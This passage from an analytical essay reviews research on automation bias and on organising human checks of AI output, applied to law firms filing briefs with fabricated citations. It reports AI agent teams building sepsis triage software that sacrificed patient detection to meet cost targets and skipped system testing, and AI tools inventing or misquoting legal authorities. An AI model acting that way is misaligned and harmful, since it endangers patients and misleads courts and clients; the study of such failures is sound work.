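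Users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the events it did not. The aid is therefore worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but on these figures it does more harm than good if a mistake made when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as serious as any other. The ratio could easily be higher in litigation. A lawyer who overlooks a useful precedent files a somewhat weaker brief, but one who files an invented precedent may face sanctions and lose the judge's trust.

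The total also makes it harder to tell how well the students checked. If they had obeyed the aid every time, they would have scored 88, almost exactly their actual score. They caught more than five of the aid's 12 failures but made five mistakes on events it had got right, so a manager who saw only the total might conclude that the students added nothing. A student who used the aid and also looked at the gauges could have got every event right. Lawyers have a similarly reliable record to check citations against, though finding and reading a case takes far longer than glancing at a gauge.

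### Whether being held accountable helps

If people make these errors partly because they hand over responsibility, holding them accountable for the results might prevent some errors. Psychologists define *accountability* as the expectation of having to explain or justify one's actions to somebody. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), summarises experiments from the 1980s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. People who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to the information they received first, and they thought more thoroughly and self-critically. This is encouraging for people who review AI drafts, because the draft is often the first thing they see.

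Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the idea with automation in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not. This is the best experimental support for individual verification duties, because it concerns the same errors as the NASA study and the researchers imposed the accountability themselves.

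The kind of accountability probably matters. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) explain in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that people can answer to a superior or to an equal, to someone whose views they know or to someone whose views they don't, and for the process they followed or for the accuracy of their conclusions. In the 2000 experiment, both kinds that worked held people accountable for results. Rule 11 makes a lawyer answer to the court for what a brief says, but the lawyer also answers to a partner for meeting the deadline and to a client for the bill, and neither of those obligations is a reason to check more of the cited cases.

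Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios that included automation failures. Varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

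A plausible explanation for the lack of a significant effect is that pilots are already accountable. They hold licences, answer to an airline, and would be on board if something went wrong. An experimenter's instruction adds little to that, but it adds more for a student taking part only for course credit, who has almost no accountability to begin with. If this is right, another certification form may also change little for lawyers, who already owe duties to the court and can lose their licences. However, the experiment may have been unable to detect a modest effect, so the non-significant result does not show that there was none.

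The finding about felt accountability is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the researchers did not assign the feeling and looked for the pattern only after the planned comparison had failed. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not help. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar result from two groups in a simulated cockpit. Participants who perceived themselves as accountable were significantly less prone to automation bias. The paper comes from the same research group and also links fewer errors to a perception, so it does little to settle whether an institution can create that perception by imposing a rule.

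Shah and Bliss (2017), a separate team, obtained a more favourable result in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. They asked 52 undergraduates to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have protected people against a bad aid. But people using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time see errors often enough to remember to check, and few lawyers would keep using a research tool that poor. The experiment does not show how accountable people behave with an aid that is nearly always right.

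The 2000 and 2017 experiments were the only published ones Wilkins found on accountability in the use of automation. In both, Wilkins noted, the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed with the participants. People tend to comply more when an authority is watching, but a lawyer drafting a brief at night is alone. Wilkins therefore ran an experiment with no authority figure present. Forty participants played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

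The two groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: how much they shared, their own score and the automated partner's score. These differences are probably not independent, because sharing affects both scores. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the game or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the direct measure of accountability. The comparison was unusually stark, since few people at work believe that nobody will keep a record of what they do. The result gives some reason to think that accountability can work at a distance, but the game involved cooperation and did not test whether people catch errors.

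### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Doctors, like pilots, are already accountable when an experiment begins. They also have expertise that students lack, so one might expect them to notice bad advice. The best-known test with medical images is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). It is one of the nine studies in Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

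Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

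These drops are very large, but they do not measure the harm the wrong suggestions did. No group read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misclassified anyway. Correct suggestions probably also raised the 80% figure. The harm from a wrong suggestion, compared with no suggestion, is likely to be smaller than the 60-point gap between the least experienced group's two scores. Sánchez therefore treats such findings as a signal that needs further testing, not as demonstrated.

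Wrong suggestions can also do harm in a system that helps overall, as in the NASA experiment. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. A hospital could reasonably adopt that system and still want to know what happens when it misses a tumour.

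### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

Language models raise a further problem because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this problem, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

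Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

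Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. These averages understate the harm from flawed recommendations, which appeared in only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

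According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. They had 12.5 minutes for each case and had recently studied how to evaluate AI output. The result is discouraging for training as a safeguard, but it does not show that the course was useless, because the trial had no untrained group and untrained doctors might have done worse.

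Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap reflects the help that right advice gave. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) avoided this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen set.

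When doctors had not seen the AI's main suggestion and it was wrong, they reached the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of consultations. When they could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of how often the display misled them, but it was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

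The 38.8% figure reflects correlated misses. The same misleading symptoms fooled the doctor and the AI, so more than two-thirds of the apparent deference in this trial might have occurred without any AI. The other medical trials may contain similar overlap. Fabricated citations are different. A lawyer working alone would practically never invent the same case as a chatbot, so a lawyer whose brief cites an invented case almost certainly accepted it from the tool. But a lawyer and an AI could both misread a confusing real judgment in the same way.

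Overall, the assistant in the Spanish trial helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. This comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the doctors working without it could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions and incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than decisions made without AI. The article also cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. If that holds for legal work, deference is likely to be greatest for misrepresented sources, which take longest to check.

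### Whether expertise protects people

More experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were harder to mislead, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. A newer experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found much stronger protection against wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description included a supposed AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was right in one version of the case and wrong in the other. No resident saw both versions.

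The ten junior residents recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, which in practice would mean missed or delayed biopsies. The ten senior residents, who had completed a specialist rotation in breast imaging, were almost as accurate when the estimate was wrong (89.3%) as when it was right (90.7%).

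The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Senior residents' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they clearly recognised the errors. Junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. They had some sense that the wrong estimates were worse, but often not enough to reject them.

The size of the errors may explain why the seniors did so much better than the experienced radiologists in the older study. Every wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read a description of the findings instead of interpreting an image. A specialist who reads a description of an obvious tumour beside a low estimate of risk can see the contradiction. Smaller errors, or errors in images that are hard to interpret, are harder to notice. The comparison between juniors and seniors is also imprecise because each group had ten people.

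For legal work, this implies that expertise helps more with some errors than with others. An experienced bankruptcy lawyer might notice that *In re Rimstat* is not about bankruptcy stays. But experience is of limited help in spotting an invented case with a plausible name, because no lawyer knows every decision. A novice who looks up the citation will do better at catching such a case than an expert who relies on judgement.

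Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. Measures that only make people more suspicious of AI could reduce automation bias but make this problem worse. Citation checks largely avoid the trade-off, because a lawyer who opens a case and finds that it supports the draft has no reason to reject it.

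### Error rates, stakes and the threat of sanctions

The researchers all had to make errors common enough to study. The NASA aid failed on 12% of events, the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, and one group of doctors in the Pakistani trial received errors in half their cases. With a 1% error rate, the 22 doctors in that group would have met about one error between them. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a lawyer whose research tool is right 99 times out of 100. Students who thought the NASA aid was wrong more often tended to make fewer commission errors. The correlation in Skitka's table is −0.44, though one sentence in the text states the reverse. This hints that frequent mistakes keep people alert. If so, experiments with many errors will understate how often people miss rare ones.

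Low stakes probably have the opposite effect. The students worked for course credit, the Turkish residents answered anonymously, and no patient was at risk in any of the simulations. People may take more care when a client's case depends on it. But professionals also work longer hours and face more interruptions than participants in an hour-long experiment, and the pilots' results suggest that giving more responsibility to people who already bear a lot of it doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

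For individual duties, the most important difference is the kind of accountability. The accountable participants in Wilkins's experiment expected an interview straight afterwards, and in the earlier experiments an authority figure was present. Participants were nearly certain that someone would look at their work, and the worst likely consequence was embarrassment. A court sanction, by contrast, may be severe, but it is uncertain and may come months later.

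Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the views of the person they will answer to. Rule 11 formally meets the timing condition, since lawyers know that they must answer for what they sign, but a duty they learned about in law school may not be on their mind while they read a draft. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short.

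The closest everyday equivalent to the successful experiments is a supervisor who tells a junior lawyer at the outset, "Before we file, I will ask you what each of these cases held." The junior remains personally responsible, but the supervisor asks every time, whether or not anyone suspects an error, and would learn within minutes whether the junior had read the cases.

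## Experiments and trials that change how checking is organised

A supervisor who asks a junior lawyer about every cited case is a second checker, which is the most obvious check to build into a workflow. The second study in Skitka's NASA programme tested adding a second checker, along with two cheaper remedies, training and an on-screen reminder.

### A second person in the cockpit

Of the study's 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Each crew completed four simulated flights with the same kind of automated aid as in the first study, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

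Skitka also varied the training. One group of students was told they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they *must*. A third group was told they must check and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the second person, the training nor the reminder made a significant difference. They also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and only the lesson about automation errors reduced this number. Students who received the lesson followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told only that they could.

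The second person's failure to reduce misses is surprising. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people whose misses are independent should together miss about 10%, or 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the study could easily have detected a drop that large. The co-pilots' multiplication problems probably explain part of the result. Second readers in law firms are in much the same position, because they usually have their own briefs to finish. Skitka also cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

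The "must verify" group most closely resembles lawyers under a law firm's policy of checking everything. Without enforcement, the instruction had no measurable effect. The lesson about automation errors cut commission errors by a third, which gives some support to the awareness clause in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But the students who received it did so just before they flew, and they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

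Another of Skitka's studies helps explain why reminders did so little. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it. People at work rarely have the time to think that the students had, or know exactly how reliable each source is. Still, the result suggests that a control should show checkers the evidence instead of telling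 them to find it.

### Forcing steps

A *forcing step* makes the checker do something, such as recording their own answer, before accepting AI output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause for a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online.

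Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. Some worked alone. Others saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, sometimes with a note on how confident the AI was. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

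| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, but people working without AI still did much better. The steps did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Such steps are therefore worth having mainly where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it usually does with citations.

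Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so an institution that chooses its tools by user preference may choose the ones that catch the fewest errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing designs to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can also reduce performance.

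Buçinca and colleagues checked whether the forcing steps helped everyone equally. Both people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only those who enjoy it became significantly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best substitute. Forcing steps may therefore be least helpful to people who don't enjoy mental effort, even though they need the steps most.

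Forcing steps could work better in law than in this experiment, because the participants could consult only a photograph. For example, a drafting tool could hide its summary of each case until the lawyer typed in what the case held. A lawyer could not honestly do this for an invented case, since there would be nothing to read. A dishonest or hurried lawyer could still ask another chatbot for the answer, much as Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

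### Making the check cheap

The explanations in the meal experiment did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. According to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), however, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

The reason is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as a lawyer does when deciding whether to check a brief. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to find the relevant passage in a cited case. If the AI adds a paragraph explaining why the case supports the argument, the draft becomes more persuasive, but checking it still takes 30 minutes. A link that opens the case at the quoted sentence might cut this to two minutes. In the meal experiment, much of the explanation concerned the carbohydrates and flavour of the suggested substitutes, but the AI's mistake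 was to overlook an ingredient on the plate. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but they had to notice that something was missing.

People don't reliably do a check just because it is easy. The NASA students could check the aid at a glance but often didn't. Easy checks are more dependable when the workflow carries them out.

Liu and Gao found a similar pattern when language models relied on a tool. They asked models to look for security flaws in code, gave them notes from an automatic code-analysis program, and made some of the notes false. False assurances that a safeguard was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the supposedly missing safeguard and found it.

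Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new data. The researchers got better results by having the model check each note against the code on its own, then showing it the notes that had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model the gain was half as large and not statistically significant, so the method may not work for all models. If human readers behave like these models, they will examine a citation lookup's warnings more closely than its "found" results.

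### Why people miss rare errors

Someone who checks may still miss an error because errors are rare. When targets become less common, people miss a larger share of those that appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in their experiment rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

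Two changes in behaviour contribute. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "nothing there" faster when targets were rare. Wanting stronger evidence is sensible in ordinary life, where a doubtful sighting of something unusual is probably a mistake.

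Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

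Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists in the second knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, although a clinic also has interruptions and a queue of other cases. Prevalence is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, because the results are similar to those from the laboratory.

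Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several simple remedies for the effect that failed, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not looked at. Filming the searchers improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect. Experiments on pairs of searchers have given conflicting results.

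Incentives may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often targets appeared influenced people's searches more than reward did, but that rewarding some targets more than others improved detection of rare ones. Penalties for missed errors could have a similar effect, though they would have to overcome a strong habit.

These experiments concern images, but looking up a citation gives a definite answer about whether the case exists, however rare fabrications are. The effect is more relevant to whether a lawyer does the lookup at all, and to how carefully they read a real case that may not support the draft. A lawyer who has opened 200 cases and found every one accurately described has good reason to skim the next.

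### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because they seldom see any, an institution can show them more. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was fake. The software also records how many of these fictitious threats each screener finds. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

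Airports mainly use the system for training and monitoring. Becker and colleagues suggest only that it could directly improve the detection of real threats. Their experiments support this indirectly. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback, either spread through the task or in a block halfway through, significantly increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary images. False alarms remained rare.

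However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the planted images helped most with whichever letter appeared more often in those images. Eye tracking suggested that students focused on shapes like the planted targets rather than searching more thoroughly. A firm that planted only invented cases in its drafts might therefore make its lawyers better at noticing invented cases but no better at noticing real cases that a draft misdescribes.

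Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted cases may still be useful, since a second reader costs far more.

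The stronger argument for planted errors is that they measure checking. An institution normally learns only about the errors somebody catches, so it cannot calculate its miss rate. If it plants 50 errors and its staff miss 15, it can estimate its miss rate at 30%, with a confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Rating individuals takes longer. Radiologists in the hospital study saw an average of about eight planted cases each, of which around four would have shown cancer, far too few to tell a careful reader from a careless one.

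Planted errors also change an individual duty to check, because a lawyer who knows that some drafts contain a deliberate mistake can expect to learn promptly whether they caught it. The threat of a court sanction alone doesn't provide that feedback. The danger is that a planted case ends up in a real filing. Evans and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem in radiology by blocking their test cases from official reports and telling radiologists about the insertion when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. A firm would need a similar block between the draft and the court that works even when the lawyer misses the mistake.

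### Deciding which cases get two readers

The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used AI to decide which mammograms should get a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

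In the new procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after a first reading, which mildly forced them to examine the images for themselves. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

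An interim analysis shows how well the score sorted the examinations.

| AI risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Women per cancer found | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | Two |

About 7% of the women were in the group with two readers, and this group had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Most second readings in the standard system therefore go to women whose mammograms almost never show cancer. In the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without it. This was a 44% reduction, from an average of 2.07 readings per woman to 1.15.

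Less reading did not lead to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

These percentages depend on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening had found 338 and 262 cancers respectively, so the detection rates are 338 ÷ (338 + 82) and 262 ÷ (262 + 93). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which met the trial's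 main test of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

The improvement in detection thus comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Standard screening may have caught many of the additional tumours in a later round. Some might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that raise this concern most. The evidence that the hospital can do without most second readings is therefore stronger than the evidence that women will be healthier as a result.

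The sorting also changed how common cancer was in each pile. Overall, screening with AI found about one cancer for every 164 women, but radiologists reading the high-risk pile could expect one in 14. Lång and colleagues told the radiologists the scores to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", expecting them to search harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was not. The low-prevalence effect predicts the same behaviour, but it also predicts that radiologists will be more likely to overlook the rare tumour with a low score. The overall count of interval cancers suggests that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits.

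The radiologists did not simply obey the software, calling back only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra high risk. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warn that evidence of safety could eventually lead to over-reliance. The score also needs maintenance. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography AI in the British health service, researchers had to recalibrate the threshold when they moved from old images to live deployment.

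The trial cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It also tested whether AI can catch what people miss, whereas a law firm needs to catch what AI gets wrong. A model may be as confident about a case it invented as about a real one, so its own risk score could put invented citations in the low-risk pile. A score based on outside evidence would be safer. For instance, a second lawyer could read every case that the lookup cannot match, or whose text does not contain the words that the brief quotes, while one lawyer reads the rest. The saving depends on the score being as informative as the one in MASAI. If cancers had been equally common at every score there, most of them would have been among the scores of 1 to 9, which got only one reader.

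### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

Researchers can also study who should be responsible for checking through experiments with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They can run the same team of agents dozens of times and change one rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out why teams of agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

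In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

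The researchers then tried to close the gap by having agents review one another's work, appointing separate reviewers, and telling reviewers to concentrate on the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably worked, and a group chat helped only in some cases. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. This instruction, which is close to a universal individual duty, did not close the gap either.

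Naming one coder as safety lead was more effective. The lead had authority to change any file and was responsible for making sure the assembled system met the safety goal. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, and it raised the share by 32 points.

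Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read records of the agents' work and note whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, which may help explain the gap between them. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap and 76% of the improvement from naming a lead. Coders who each saw one module often never ran the whole system, and when problems appeared, they tended to treat them as outside their assignment. The explanation was weaker for a second task, a news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

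The result agrees with the economic argument for naming one person when a team shares a loss, but the lead here also had a specific job in the workflow, a view of the whole product and the power to correct it. In *Mata*, by contrast, LoDuca was answerable for the brief, but no step in the workflow made him open the cases.

Agents are a limited stand-in for people. Each team's agents all ran on the same Claude model, so their misses were probably more correlated than those of human colleagues. Agents also have no licence to lose, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to penalties. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents keep to their assigned tasks partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely, whereas a human colleague may keep quiet out of politeness or fatigue. The main measure was how a team balanced safety against cost, not whether it noticed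 false statements.

The human evidence on shared checking is similar, since the NASA crews gained nothing from a second person or an instruction to verify. None of those crews had a safety lead, so the evidence is less informative about that role. A law firm could test it directly. On some briefs, one lawyer would have the job of opening every cited case and the authority to stop the filing. On the others, the whole team would share the checking. The firm would plant a few errors in both sets and compare how many each arrangement caught.

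## What court records show about how fabricated citations got through

Most of the evidence about checking in real law firms comes from cases in which it failed. When a court finds an invented authority in a filing, it usually makes the lawyers explain who drafted the document, who reviewed it and why nobody noticed. These explanations show which safeguards existed and where each one failed. Invented citations got through in *Mata*, where the lawyers had very few safeguards, and again in April 2026 at a firm that had many.

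### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan. Its clients were liquidators whom a court in the British Virgin Islands had put in charge of companies linked to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman faces American charges over forced-labour scam compounds. The liquidators wanted temporary powers in the United States, including the power to demand documents, until the Manhattan court decided whether to recognise the foreign proceedings. Boies Schiller Flexner, another prominent firm, opposed them on behalf of companies in the group.

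Boies Schiller found the errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn that Saturday, admitting that the motion contained AI "hallucinations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints the substance of his letter.

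Dietderich attached a three-page list of corrections. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* counts roughly 40 in the motion, the petition and several supporting documents. The ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* cites the *New York Times*'s count of about three dozen. Some of the errors were clerical slips that the firm did not blame on AI. Others were quotations that do not appear in the real cases cited for them. Checking only that each case existed would have missed these. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, adds that some corrections replaced or removed authorities that an AI tool appeared to have invented. The firm also misquoted the bankruptcy code, according to City AM's *Elite law firm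 apologises for AI 'hallucinations' in bankruptcy case*.

The firm had tried to prevent this. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified completion. The training included repeated warnings about invented cases and inaccurate quotations, examples of what had happened to other lawyers, and an instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required lawyers to check every citation they got from an AI program. The firm also had a process for reviewing citations, whether or not they came from AI. Dietderich told the court that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had not caught the errors.

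The training and the manual both relied on each lawyer's duty to check. The firm strictly enforced a rule that lawyers finish the course before using the tools, but this showed only that they had been told to check. Dietderich's letter describes no step that would have stopped a motion with an unchecked citation from leaving the firm.

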